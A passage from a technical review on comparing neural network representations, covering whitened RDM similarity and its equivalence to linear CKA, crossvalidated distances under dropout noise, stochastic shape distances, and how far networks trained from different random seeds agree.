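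In all three designs, the plain measures fell clearly short of this bound. Whitening substantially improved the Pearson correlation for ordinary distances and the cosine for crossvalidated distances, and often brought them close to the bound. Treating all true distances as zero therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, at least at these signal strengths. Diedrichsen and colleagues also cite earlier simulations in which ignoring the covariance led to 3–12% fewer correct choices than the likelihood-ratio test.

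The benefit appeared to grow with the number of stimuli, but the three designs also differed in other ways. To isolate the effect of the number of stimuli, Diedrichsen and colleagues relabeled simulated five-finger data with 32 repeats. The even repeats kept the labels 1 to 5, and the odd repeats became stimuli 6 to 10, which gave 10 stimuli with 16 repeats. Two more rounds gave 20 stimuli with 8 repeats, then 40 with 4. The accuracy of the likelihood-ratio test stayed roughly constant, as it should when the data are the same, but the WUC's advantage over the plain cosine increased with each round. This agrees with the eigenvalues, whose largest ratio rises from 5 to 40.

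The noise in these simulations exactly matched the assumptions behind V. The WUC's advantage also grew with the number of stimuli when the noise was moderately skewed or had heavy tails. In the 31-movement design, whitening still helped when noise was correlated between neighboring voxels. At the strongest correlation, the whitened Pearson correlation chose the right model 64.3% of the time, compared with 62.4% for the likelihood-ratio test, which was no longer an upper bound because it assumed independent voxels.

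Schütt and colleagues later compared more measures, using AlexNet as the simulated brain. Each simulated voxel took a randomly weighted average of nearby units' activations, and the simulation then added fMRI-like noise. To assess how well each measure separated the network's layers, they divided the variance between the layers' average scores by the variance of a single layer's score over repeated simulations. The whitened cosine separated the layers best, followed by the whitened Pearson correlation and then the plain versions of both. Rank correlations did at least as well as the plain measures, although they require fewer assumptions.

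Diedrichsen and colleagues conclude that whitening never makes inference worse, and they see no reason to use the plain versions. The simulations support this conclusion for fMRI-like noise. Whether it holds for other kinds of error depends on how well V describes them.

### Linear CKA already includes whitening

Linear CKA compares similarities instead of distances. For each network, the analyst subtracts every unit's average over the stimuli and then takes the inner product of every pair of patterns, which gives a K × K matrix G. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) multiplies the matching entries of two such matrices and adds up the products. Linear CKA is the normalized version:

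CKA = HSIC(A, B) / √(HSIC(A, A) × HSIC(B, B)).

It is therefore a cosine between two lists of inner products. Statisticians had already introduced it as the RV coefficient, and *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) also uses that name.

Diedrichsen and colleagues prove that linear CKA equals the whitened RDM cosine similarity if the distances are ordinary squared Euclidean distances and V assumes independent, equal noise. The squared distance between two patterns depends on three inner products:

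dᵢⱼ = Gᵢᵢ + Gⱼⱼ − 2Gᵢⱼ.

If the data are pure noise of this kind, the inner products have uncorrelated errors before centering. The errors in distances 1–2 and 1–3 are correlated only because both distances contain the inner product of pattern 1 with itself. Whitening removes this correlation, so comparing whitened distances amounts to comparing inner products.

Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, reaches the same score without mentioning noise. To center an RDM, one subtracts the row mean and column mean from each entry, then adds back the overall mean. The cosine between two centered RDMs is linear CKA. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) points out that the same centered matrices, without the cosine's normalization, define the centered kernel distance (CKD).

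The first section compared two networks whose distances for cat–dog, cat–truck and dog–truck were 0, 8, 8 and 8, 8, 0. Their plain cosine was 0.5. Up to a constant factor, centering turns the two RDMs into these matrices:

| First network | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Truck | −2 | −2 | 4 |

| Second network | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
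| Cat | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Dog | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Truck | −2 | 1 | 1 |

The products of matching entries add up to 9, and the squared entries of each matrix add up to 36, so linear CKA is 9/36 = 0.25. Weighting the original three distances by V⁻¹ also gives 0.25.

The equivalence saves a lot of computation. For 1,000 images, V would have about 250 billion entries, whereas linear CKA needs only a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix from each network. It also means that machine learning studies that report linear CKA already use RDM whitening, whether or not their errors have the covariance that V assumes.

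The WUC adds crossvalidation to linear CKA, because noise otherwise still inflates the score. If noise adds 20 to every distance in the example, linear CKA rises from 0.25 to 0.94. Crossvalidation can prevent this by computing each inner product between patterns from different repeats and averaging over all pairs of repeats. The WUC also accepts any noise covariance between stimuli, so it can allow for some stimuli being noisier than others. Crossvalidation changes nothing in a deterministic network, so the WUC with the standard V is the same as linear CKA there.

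### High scores and the equal-distance model

WUC values are often close to 1 for most models in a comparison and tend to be much higher than Pearson correlations. True distances are never negative, so a model gets credit merely for predicting that the stimuli differ. Diedrichsen and colleagues therefore recommend adding a null model in which all distances are equal and judging the other models against its score.

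In the first section, the distances between the three photographs were 4.5, 12.5 and 8. The null model, which sets all three distances to 1, has a whitened cosine of 0.87 with them. A network that scored 0.85 would therefore fit worse than a model with no information about how the photographs differ.

The null model's score also varies between layers. For noise-free distances, the linear CKA formula gives a score of √(D/(K − 1)), where D is the effective dimensionality of the patterns, defined as the squared sum of the eigenvalues of G divided by the sum of their squares. D is 1 if all the patterns lie on a line, and K − 1 if they spread equally in every available direction. In the photograph example, D is 1.53, which gives √(1.53/2) = 0.87. With 1,000 images, a layer with an effective dimensionality of 50 would give 0.22, and one with 500 would give 0.71. A score of 0.6 would therefore be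 well above the null model's score for the first layer but below it for the second, so a study that compares layers needs a separate baseline for each.

The null model also helps explain why wide layers can look similar by chance. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that uncorrected CKA depends strongly on the ratio of units to stimuli, even for unrelated random matrices. With many independent random units, all stimuli are about equally far apart, so two unrelated layers of this kind both resemble the null model and therefore each other.

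A WUC of zero means that no linear combination of the model's features predicts the measured patterns better than chance. A model that predicts a positive distance for any pair of stimuli that differ in the data always has a plain cosine above zero, but its WUC can still be zero, contrary to what Diedrichsen and colleagues write. Suppose one network places the cat, the truck and the dog at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, and another places the cat and the dog at 1 and the truck at −2. The squared distances for cat–dog, cat–truck and dog–truck are 4, 1, 1 in the first network and 0, 9, 9 in the second. Both networks separate the truck from the two animals, but the WUC is exactly zero because the positions in the two networks are uncorrelated. The plain cosine is 1/3, which Williams identifies as the lowest value it can take for three points in a plane.

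### Errors that V does not describe

Williams concludes that statistical methods developed for RSA can be applied directly to CKA. The equivalence holds for any pair of networks, but the argument that whitening makes the best use of noisy data holds only if the errors are like those in V.

Deterministic networks have no such errors. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) used the whitened Pearson correlation to compare the final representational layers of 20 vision models on 1,854 photographs, before and after fitting the models to human similarity judgments. They used ordinary squared Euclidean distances, computed from activations without measurement noise. Here, whitening is a choice about which differences between RDMs should count most, and it reduces the weight of each image's average distance to the rest. *Extremely coarse learning objectives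 induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares correlation distances by rank correlation, with no crossvalidation, noise whitening or bias correction.

Comparison scores vary with the choice of images even when the network has no noise. Schütt (2024), in *Bayesian Comparisons Between Representations*, measured this variation for 25 layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50, another image classifier, using 100 random samples of 100 photographs each. The median standard deviation was 0.016 for linear CKA and 0.070 for the Pearson correlation between RDMs, and Schütt advises against using that correlation for network layers. Its instability seems to come from subtracting the mean, and probably not from the lack of whitening. When Schütt converted the cosines to angles, the median was 0.025 for linear CKA and 0.021 for the plain cosine, so the unwhitened score was slightly more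 stable. The scores also have different ranges, so a smaller standard deviation doesn't by itself make a score better at telling layers apart.

V may also poorly describe a network with only a little activation noise. It covers the error from multiplying noise by noise, which dominates when the signal is weak. With two repeats, a true distance of 1 and a noise variance v of 0.1, this error accounts for only about 5% of the crossvalidated distance's variance, according to the variance formula in the previous section. The rest comes from multiplying the true difference by noise, and its correlations depend on the geometry. If the noise is independent across stimuli and units, the correlation between two distances that share a stimulus is half the cosine of the angle between their pattern differences. For the photographs in the first section, this gives 0.3 for the two distances that share the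 cat, 0 for those that share the dog and 0.4 for those that share the truck, while V has 0.25 for all three. These values are derived from the formula, and the fMRI-based simulations do not establish how much the mismatch would reduce accuracy in a network.

Seed variation may not have this covariance either. A new seed may change how the network represents whole categories of stimuli, rather than adding independent error to each pattern. If one instance separates animals from vehicles more strongly than another, its cat–truck and dog–car distances will both be larger, even though the two pairs share no stimulus and their errors are therefore uncorrelated under V. This is inferred from the assumptions behind V; Diedrichsen and colleagues did not test it.

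Ten network instances are far too few to estimate the covariance from the variation across seeds. For 499,500 distances, the covariance matrix has about 125 billion distinct entries. Ten RDMs vary around their mean in at most nine directions, so the estimated variance would be zero in at least 499,491 others, and the matrix would have no inverse. Strong regularization, such as shrinking the estimate toward V, would make it invertible, but the weights would then depend almost entirely on the assumed structure.

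## Repeated noisy passes through one trained network

Repeated passes through one noisy network are the closest equivalent to repeated runs in a brain scanner. The weights are fixed, so only the noise differs between passes, and unit 7 in the first pass is still unit 7 in the second. If dropout or injected noise draws new random numbers on every pass, the errors are independent and the crossvalidated distance is unbiased. An analyst can break this independence by accident, for example by resetting the random number generator before each pass. Both passes then contain the same noise, and the crossvalidated distance is as biased as one computed from a single noisy pass.

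With the noise switched off, crossvalidation changes nothing, and the units cannot be whitened because the noise covariance is all zeros and has no inverse. Guo and Schütt, in *(Bonus) Tutorial 4*, a Neuromatch Academy lesson on geometry and noise, note that the crossnobis distance with an identity covariance matrix is the crossvalidated Euclidean distance, which for a noise-free network is the ordinary Euclidean distance. The covariance of the patterns across stimuli is a poor substitute for the noise covariance, because whitening with it makes all distances equal if the patterns are linearly independent, as they easily can be in a wide layer.

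### Three stimuli under dropout

The following layer has six units, three of which are silent for all three stimuli.

| Stimulus | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Units 4–6 | Mean-square activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 4 |

Any two of these patterns differ by 3 in two units and agree in the rest, so all squared distances are (9 + 9)/6 = 3.

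Dropout with a keep probability of 0.5 sets each activation to zero half the time. The usual implementation doubles the remaining activations to preserve the mean. An activation x becomes either 0 or 2x, so its variance is x². The noise variance of a stimulus, averaged over units, therefore equals its mean-square activation, which is 1 for A and B and 4 for C.

Suppose each stimulus gets its own random mask (the pattern of silenced units) and the analyst averages two passes. In one pass, the variance v of a pattern difference is 1 + 1 = 2 for A–B and 1 + 4 = 5 for the other two pairs. Averaging two passes halves these variances, so the ordinary distances exceed the true ones on average by 1 for A–B and by 2.5 for the other two pairs. If all stimuli within a pass share one mask instead, dropout either removes or doubles each unit's difference between two patterns. Then v equals the true distance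 of 3, and the bias is 1.5 for every pair.

| Pair | True distance | Ordinary, separate masks | Ordinary, shared mask | Crossvalidated, either design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 3 |
| A–C | 3 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| B–C | 3 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

These are expected values. Crossvalidation gives 3 on average in both designs because the masks are independent between passes. For example, under a shared mask, the difference of 3 between A and B in unit 2 becomes 0 or 6. The product of the differences from two passes is 36 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 9, the square of the true difference.

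Separate masks make C look further from the other two stimuli only because its activations are larger. This bias changes the relative distances, so correlating RDMs cannot remove it. A shared mask multiplies every expected distance by the same factor, 1 + (1 − p)/(pM) for keep probability p and M passes, which the usual comparison measures ignore. Crossvalidation is then not worthwhile if only relative distances matter, because it would remove a harmless bias but, in this example, make the standard deviation 1.7 times as large relative to the mean. Software usually draws a separate mask for each image in a batch, so an analyst who wants a shared mask has to set it up. Weight noise is already shared across stimuli if the weights are drawn only once for the whole pass.

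With only six units, a crossvalidated distance from two passes is very imprecise. For A–B with separate masks, its standard deviation is 2.5. The standard deviation would fall to 0.08 in a layer made of 1,000 copies of these six units, each copy with its own mask, but the bias of the ordinary distance would still be 1. In wide layers, crossvalidation therefore adds little error compared with the bias it removes.

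With 100 passes, the ordinary distances in the example would be too large by only 0.02 or 0.05. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025), a study of errors from sampling neurons, assumes that averaging has already made the noise between trials manageable. Averaging over many passes is easy in a small network, but an unbiased estimate from two passes is more useful in a large one, where each pass takes a lot of compute.

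Separate masks also affect RDM whitening. If stimuli A, B and C have noise variances of 1, 1 and 4, and the noise is treated as equally strong in all units, the errors in the A–C and B–C distances have a correlation of 0.64, while the error in A–B has a correlation of only 0.1 with either of them. In the standard V, all three correlations are 0.25. Analysts who use the WUC with dropout should therefore supply the noise variance of each stimulus, which is easy to calculate from the activations.

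These results follow from the formulas for dropout and crossvalidation, not from a published experiment. There is evidence, though, that dropout noise grows with the size of the activations. In *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained a small classifier on handwritten digits and left dropout on afterwards. They ran each image through the network several times and measured the largest Euclidean distance between any two of its patterns in the last layer. This spread increased with the average length of the patterns, and did so almost identically for digits and for unfamiliar images from another dataset. After ten rounds of training, the unfamiliar images had the smaller spread, which would wrongly suggest that the network was more certain about them. They had the larger spread when it was measured with cosine distance,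 which ignores length.

Nguyen and colleagues also simulated a two-layer network to show how noise accumulates. The variance of the second layer's pattern length was 3,124 with dropout only in that layer and 4,526, or 45% higher, with dropout in both layers. The mean length fell from 606 to 501, although Nguyen and colleagues describe the lengths as inflated. It apparently fell because the simulation did not rescale the surviving activations. With rescaling and a keep probability of 0.5, a single pass doubles the expected squared length. These experiments compared passes of the same image, so they support the noise model in the example but do not test the distances between different images.

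### What the mean over passes estimates

Crossvalidation targets the mean noisy response. Rescaling makes this mean equal to the noise-free response in the layer where dropout acts, but not after a nonlinearity.

Suppose a unit in the next layer subtracts one activation from another and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. One stimulus produces the activations (1, 1) and another (0, 0). Without noise, the unit outputs zero for both, so their distance is zero. With the same dropout as before, the first stimulus produces (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) or (2, 2) with equal probability. The unit then outputs 2 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, for a mean of 0.5. It always outputs 0 for the second stimulus. The crossvalidated squared distance therefore averages 0.25, regardless of the number of passes.

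The relevant distance depends on how people use the network. They normally switch dropout off after training, and a single noise-free pass then gives the exact RDM. Crossvalidating dropout passes would take more computation and give an unbiased estimate of a different quantity, the distances between mean noisy responses. Those distances are more relevant when noise remains part of the computation, as in a variational autoencoder or a network run with dropout to estimate uncertainty. Noisy passes are also useful for testing estimators, because thousands of them can provide a nearly exact reference, which brain recordings cannot.

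One could easily measure how far the two RDMs differ in a trained network by comparing the noise-free RDM with an average over many passes. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) made a related comparison in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained small networks on handwritten digits, with Gaussian noise in the hidden layers, with dropout or with neither. The noise-free networks made an average of 50 errors on the validation images over eight random seeds. Networks with Gaussian noise averaged 51 errors at a standard deviation of 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5, while those with dropout averaged 39. The patterns in the dropout networks and in the networks with weak noise had a high cosine similarity to those in the noise-free network. The similarity declined as the noise increased and was lower in the second and third layers than in the first and last.

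This suggests that moderate noise during training does not greatly change what a network learns. But Goldfeld and colleagues switched off all noise before comparing the patterns, so the experiment doesn't show whether the mean of noisy passes resembles a noise-free pass. The networks in each comparison also had the same initial weights and received the training images in the same order. This made their units comparable one by one, but it means the experiment doesn't show how dropout affects agreement between networks trained from different seeds.

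The type of noise may also matter. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyzes deep linear networks that compute the same function with different internal representations. Robustness to weight noise selects task-specific representations, but robustness to input noise does not.

### Choosing a covariance for whitening

The analyst often chooses the noise in a network and so determines the geometry that unit whitening produces, whereas the noise covariance in a brain recording is a property of the data.

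| Source of noise | Covariance across units | Effect of whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, independent Gaussian noise added to the layer | σ²I | Divides every squared distance by σ² |
| Dropout in the layer | Diagonal, proportional to each unit's mean-square activation | Gives every unit the same mean-square activation |
| Equal, independent noise added before a linear layer with weights W | σ²WᵀW | Restores the distances before the linear layer, if W is invertible |
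| Small changes to the input image | Depends on how these changes move the patterns | Reduces differences that resemble the effects of these changes |

The first option leaves the relative distances unchanged, but dropout changes them. In the six-unit example, the dropout variances, averaged over the three stimuli, are 6, 3 and 3 for the active units. Dividing the squared differences by these variances and averaging over all six units gives 1 for A–B and 0.75 for the other two pairs. The three distances were equal before whitening, but now A and B are the furthest apart. Crossvalidation would not change this, because 1 and 0.75 are the true whitened distances.

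Whitening by dropout noise also gives weak units as much influence as strong ones, so it discards the scale information that Kornblith and colleagues want to preserve. The result also depends on the choice of units, because dropout silences units individually. If one network's layer is a rotated copy of another's, their noise-free Euclidean RDMs are identical, but dropout in each will generally give different covariances and therefore different whitened RDMs.

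Noise from an earlier layer has a less obvious effect. Let δ be the difference between two patterns before a linear layer, written as a row, so that the difference after it is δW. If the noise before the layer has covariance σ²I, the noise after it has covariance σ²WᵀW. For an invertible W, the squared Mahalanobis distance after the layer, before dividing by the number of units, is

δW(σ²WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀδᵀ = δδᵀ/σ².

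The weights have disappeared. Whitening has undone whatever the layer did to the geometry, which defeats the purpose if the analyst wants to know how layers differ. Nonlinearities prevent an exact cancellation, but the same tendency should remain when the noise is small. (Noise that travels through the network also makes the errors of different layers within one pass correlated.)

Dropout in the earlier layer makes the noise depend on the stimulus. Nguyen and colleagues show that the variance it causes in an output unit is proportional to the sum of (weight × activation)² over the input units. A photograph that strongly activates the earlier layer therefore produces noisier patterns in the next layer, and output units with similar weights share much of this noise. A single covariance matrix for all photographs can describe only the average noise across them.

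Altering the input image, for example with small shifts or added pixel noise, can produce repeated measurements even from a deterministic network. The analyst then estimates distances between average responses to altered images. Small shifts move each photograph's response pattern in roughly two directions, one for horizontal and one for vertical movement, and whitening reduces differences along these directions. This is appropriate unless the analyst wants to compare how the networks respond to position. Other work, including *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (2026), compares networks trained with different image alterations.

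Noise in a network can have nearly the same effect as a change to its input. In *Categorical Perception* (2021), Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal describe earlier work in which researchers converted dropout noise into new training images. For each noisy activity pattern, they searched for an image that would produce nearly the same pattern without noise. Training a deterministic network on these images worked about as well as dropout.

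Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal define the local geometry of a noisy layer through Fisher information, which measures how much the distribution of responses changes when the stimulus changes slightly. If the noise is normal and has the same covariance for all stimuli, the Fisher information multiplied by the square of a small stimulus change is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the mean responses before and after the change. Whitened distances therefore measure how easily an ideal observer could use the noisy responses to tell two stimuli apart, provided the covariance describes noise that actually limits the network.

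The Mahalanobis distance reflects how well two stimuli can be told apart only if its covariance describes the noise actually present. Guo and Schütt simulated 10 stimuli with either equal, independent noise or correlated noise, and trained a classifier to separate each pair. When the noise was correlated, the Mahalanobis distance with the correct covariance predicted classification accuracy better than the Euclidean distance. The Euclidean distance was the better predictor when the noise was independent but the Mahalanobis distance still used the correlated covariance.

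If a network normally runs without noise, there is usually no reason to prefer one of these covariances, and unwhitened distances are the natural default. If noise stays on in normal use, the covariance of that noise is the obvious choice.

### Silent and nearly silent units

Dropout cannot add noise to a unit whose activation is zero. In the example, units 4 to 6 have no noise for any stimulus, so the noise covariance matrix has no inverse. The shrinkage used for fMRI does not fix this, because the diagonal matrix it mixes in has the same zeros.

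If dropout acts in the same layer, the analyst can simply remove units without dropout noise, because they are zero for every stimulus and add nothing to any distance. Removing them changes only the divisor. The analyst can also add a constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, as Guo and Schütt do in their simulation. Duong and colleagues shrink their covariance estimates toward an identity matrix and choose the amount by crossvalidation. Both methods prevent zeros on the diagonal, but the result depends on how large the constant is relative to the layer's activations.

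Nearly silent units are a bigger problem, because whitening with dropout noise can let a few of them dominate the RDM. Suppose that a unit responds to just one of 1,000 photographs, with activation x. At a keep probability of 0.5, its average noise variance is x²/1,000. After whitening, it therefore adds x²/(x²/1,000) = 1,000 to the summed squared difference between that photograph and any other, however small x is. A unit that is 1 for half the photographs and −1 for the others never adds more than 4. More passes would not help, because the covariance estimate is already correct.

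Sampling error in the covariance is otherwise a smaller problem than in fMRI. For dropout in a single layer, the analyst can calculate the covariance exactly from the activations. For other noise, passing 1,000 photographs through the network ten times each leaves 9,000 independent residuals after each photograph's mean is subtracted. This is enough for an invertible estimate in a layer of 4,096 units, provided that the noise varies in all 4,096 directions. If a layer of 100 noisy units feeds a linear layer of 1,000 units, the noise in the linear layer can vary in at most 100 directions, and more passes will not make the estimate invertible.

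### Noise as part of the representation

Crossvalidation treats noise as an error to remove, but Duong and colleagues argue that the size and shape of the noise are also worth comparing. Two networks can have the same mean responses even if one is so noisy that its responses to different stimuli overlap. A decoder that uses single passes would perform much worse on the noisier network.

Their stochastic shape distance extends the shape distance from the first section. For each stimulus, network i has a mean response μᵢ and a noise covariance Σᵢ. The squared difference between networks i and j for one stimulus is

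α‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² + (2 − α) min_U ‖Σᵢ^(1/2) − Σⱼ^(1/2)U‖²,

where U ranges over all orthogonal matrices. The method averages this quantity over stimuli, rotates one network's activation space to make the average as small as possible and takes the square root. The weight α runs from 0, which compares only the covariances, to 2, which compares only the means. At α = 1 and with normally distributed noise, the formula gives the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For a single unit with means of 0 and 3 and standard deviations of 1 and 5 in the two networks, it is 3² + 4² = 25.

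Duong and colleagues first tested the measure on 99 artificial networks with two units and five inputs. All had the same mean responses, apart from random rotations, but their noise differed in strength and correlation. With α = 1, the distances between networks recovered the grid of noise settings. Comparing only the means did not recover it. Comparing only the covariances also failed, because a 90-degree rotation can turn a positive noise correlation into a negative one. RSA, linear CKA and RSA with Mahalanobis distances failed too.

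Euclidean RSA and CKA failed because their estimand was the same for all 99 networks. The Mahalanobis result depends on the design. The five mean responses lay on a straight line, so whitening multiplied all the distances within a network by the same factor, which does not affect the correlations used to compare RDMs. If the means had been spread over two dimensions, whitening could also have changed the relative distances. Even then, a scale-invariant comparison, including the WUC, could not have detected a difference in noise strength alone. An unnormalized measure such as the CKD could reflect that difference if the patterns were whitened first. *Centered Kernel Distance* offers an unbiased estimator that uses two trials per stimulus and allows for noise that is correlated across neurons.

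The same study applied stochastic shape distances to recordings from the visual cortex of 31 mice, which saw 6 striped gratings and 119 natural scenes 50 times each. Differences between mice in noise covariance were about as large as differences in mean responses, and the two were only weakly correlated. The covariances differed more for gratings, and the means differed more for natural scenes. Noise still biases the squared difference between estimated means, as in an ordinary distance, although 50 repeats should keep this bias fairly small.

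Variational autoencoders avoid the sampling problem because their encoder directly outputs a mean and a covariance for each image. Duong and colleagues compared 1,800 variational autoencoders trained with six objectives, six strengths of regularization and 50 seeds for each combination. Trained networks differed mainly in their means, while untrained ones differed mainly in their covariances. To test whether the distances carried useful information, the researchers predicted each network's training settings from its nearest neighbors. Many of these predictions were more accurate when the distance included the covariances. The researchers could also often predict a network's random seed from its neighbors, which suggests that the learned features depended partly on chance.

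A third experiment compared 339 image classifiers trained on images with Gaussian noise in random patches. The patch size, noise level and seed varied between classifiers. Their architectures were deterministic, so Duong and colleagues added noise to the whole image at test time and let it spread through the network. Comparing the networks by their means gave a clearly different arrangement from comparing them by their covariances. With weak test noise, the covariances alone placed the networks roughly in a grid of patch size against training noise. Networks that differed only in their seed tended to be close together. The results changed with the amount of test noise, so any conclusion applies to a particular level of it.

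These experiments make a good case for comparing noise when training determines it, as in a variational autoencoder. The case is weaker for dropout in the layer under study, because the covariance there follows entirely from the activations and the keep probability, so it adds no information about the network beyond the noise-free patterns. Input noise is an intermediate case. The analyst chooses its strength, but its shape in later layers shows which changes to an image the network amplifies or suppresses.

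*Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to responses that unfold over time. The researchers built three dynamical systems with different internal dynamics whose mean responses and noise covariances match at every moment. Stochastic shape distance could not distinguish the systems, because it treats each moment as a separate stimulus. The new measure also compares how noise at one moment relates to noise at later ones, and it separated all three. The researchers also applied it to models of the motor system and to diffusion models, which generate images from noise in many steps. If a layer responds only once per pass, there are no later moments to compare, so the measure reduces to the stochastic shape distance.

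## Ten networks that differ only in their random seed

Averaging over many noisy passes still describes only one trained network, and training again from another seed could produce a different geometry. Mehrer and colleagues measured this variation in image classifiers, using the same RDM methods that neuroscientists use to compare models with brains. They trained ten instances each of the nine-layer All-CNN-C and the seven-layer All-CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. All instances of an architecture received the same images in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. Accuracy ranged from 84.4% to 85.9% for All-CNN-C and from 77.6% to 78.95% for All-CNN-7.

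The researchers then computed an RDM for every layer from 1,000 test images, 100 per category. For each of the 45 pairs of instances, they computed the representational consistency, which is the squared Pearson correlation between the two RDMs, or the share of variance they have in common. The instances ran without dropout, so measurement noise does not contribute to any disagreement between them.

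### Agreement by depth and distance measure

In the first layer, the instances had very similar RDMs. Agreement then fell with depth, to 44% in All-CNN-C (an ordinary correlation of about 0.67) and 71% in All-CNN-7 (about 0.84). To judge the size of the effect, Mehrer and colleagues also trained pairs of networks from the same seed on separate halves of the images in each category. Changing the images reduced agreement about as much as changing the seed.

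Ten instances of AlexNet, trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, showed a similar but uneven decline. Agreement was lowest in fc6, the first fully connected layer, at 62%, and rose to 84% in the penultimate layer. The early layers differed little between instances. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* puts agreement in the third layer above 95%, based on a graph in the 2020 paper. Seed variation is thus a smaller concern for studies that use early layers, as many models of early visual cortex do.

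In the later layers of All-CNN-C, different layers of one instance could resemble each other more than the same layer did in two instances. This complicates matching layers across networks by finding the most similar RDM. The relations between layers may still be reproducible. *Logic Before Language* (2026), a study of language models, reports CKA scores between all pairs of layers within each network, and the pattern of these scores correlated above 0.99 between three seeds. However, two networks can have the same pattern of similarity among their own layers without representing the stimuli in the same way.

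All the figures from 2020 so far use the correlation distance. Agreement also fell with depth when Mehrer and colleagues used the cosine distance, the Euclidean distance or the difference in the length of the activation patterns, but the size of the drop varied. In the final layer of All-CNN-C, agreement was 74% for Euclidean distances, compared with 44% for correlation distances. Euclidean distances also reflect how strongly each image activates the layer, and Mehrer and colleagues suggest that this may hide subtler differences between patterns. When they scaled all patterns to the same length first, agreement was lower. (The squared Euclidean distance between patterns of length 1 is twice their cosine distance, so this check is closely related to the cosine analysis.)

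Part of the disagreement in correlation distances may arise because the measure is sensitive to some rotations. Subtracting each unit's average over all images reduces this sensitivity, but it raised the agreement for correlation and cosine distances only slightly.

Studies that use CKA tend to report higher agreement. *On the Internal Representations of Graph Metanetworks* (2025) compared five pairs of differently initialized networks per architecture and found scores between 0.9 and 1 at every layer of its ordinary fully connected and convolutional networks. *Visual perception of liquids* compared 100 instances of one network, which differed in both initial weights and the order of training images, and found scores just below 1 in the first layer. These scores are not comparable with the 44% because CKA is not squared and does not subtract the average distance, and because the networks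 and images were different. The decline with depth holds across several distance measures in the 2020 networks, but the amount of agreement between seeds can only be interpreted if the measure and layer are given.

### Single images and category centroids

A classifier has to separate cats from trucks, but its training objective doesn't specify how to arrange the cat images relative to one another. Mehrer and colleagues tested whether networks trained from different seeds differ mainly in how they arrange categories or in how they arrange images within each category. They averaged the patterns of the 100 images in each category into ten centroids, then compared the 45 distances between centroids across networks. The results for the final layer of All-CNN-C were as follows.

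| Distance measure | Agreement on single images | Agreement on category centroids |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Euclidean | 0.74 | 0.95 |

The instances thus largely agree on the arrangement of categories. Mehrer and colleagues found that agreement on distances between images of the same category fell with depth about as much as agreement on the full RDM.

These within-category distances make up only about a tenth of the RDM (49,500 of 499,500 distances), but placing individual images differently also changes the between-category distances. Suppose one network places two cats at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and two trucks at (4, 1) and (4, −1), and a second network swaps the two trucks. Both networks have the same category centroids and the same within-category distances, but the first cat is now closer to the other truck. The squared distances from the cats to the trucks, divided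 by the number of units (two), are 8, 10, 10 and 8 in the first network and 10, 8, 8 and 10 in the second. The representational consistency of the two networks is 0.78.

If each seed shifted every image's pattern independently, averaging 100 images would cancel most of the shifts, and centroids would still agree much better than single images. High agreement on centroids therefore does not by itself show that seed variation differs from independent noise. To test whether averaging alone was responsible, Mehrer and colleagues also computed centroids of randomly chosen groups of images, and these agreed less, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.81. However, averaging random groups also cancels most of the true differences between the groups, so this check cannot rule out independent shifts.

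Other evidence suggests that the variation has structure. *Convergent Learning* (2015) found that networks with different initial weights share a core representation, while some rare features appear in one network but not in another. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Accounting for the reliability of deep neural networks in representational modeling*, cite their earlier finding that some dimensions of a representation emerge from every initialization and others are not reproducible at all. A feature or dimension usually affects many images, so its absence from one network would change many distances together. This supports the earlier suspicion that the standard V for RDM whitening describes seed variation poorly. Whether seeds can still serve as repeated measurements is a separate question.

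### Dropout during training and testing

The training objective leaves the positions of individual images largely unconstrained, so additional constraints during training might make instances more alike. Mehrer and colleagues trained ten instances of All-CNN-C at each of nine dropout levels from 0 to 0.8 (the probability of silencing a unit), then measured agreement between instances in the final layer.

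| Dropout in training | Dropout in testing | Agreement on single images |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 44% |
| 0.6 | None | 64.7% |
| 0.6 | 0.6, average of ten RDMs | 67.8% |

The best dropout level was 0.6. Most of the improvement came from dropout in training, which changes what the networks learn. Dropout in testing added about three percentage points when the researchers averaged ten RDMs per instance, and agreement increased with the number of RDMs averaged. Shared noise may have contributed to this small gain, because averaging RDMs does not remove the bias from dropout noise and the instances used the same dropout masks.

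Dropout in training seems to help by pulling the images of each category closer together. In the example above, halving the spread moves the cats to (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5) and the trucks to (4, 0.5) and (4, −0.5). If the second network again swaps the trucks, the consistency is 0.99 instead of 0.78. The positions of individual images now affect the consistency much less than the distance between the categories, which is the same in both networks.

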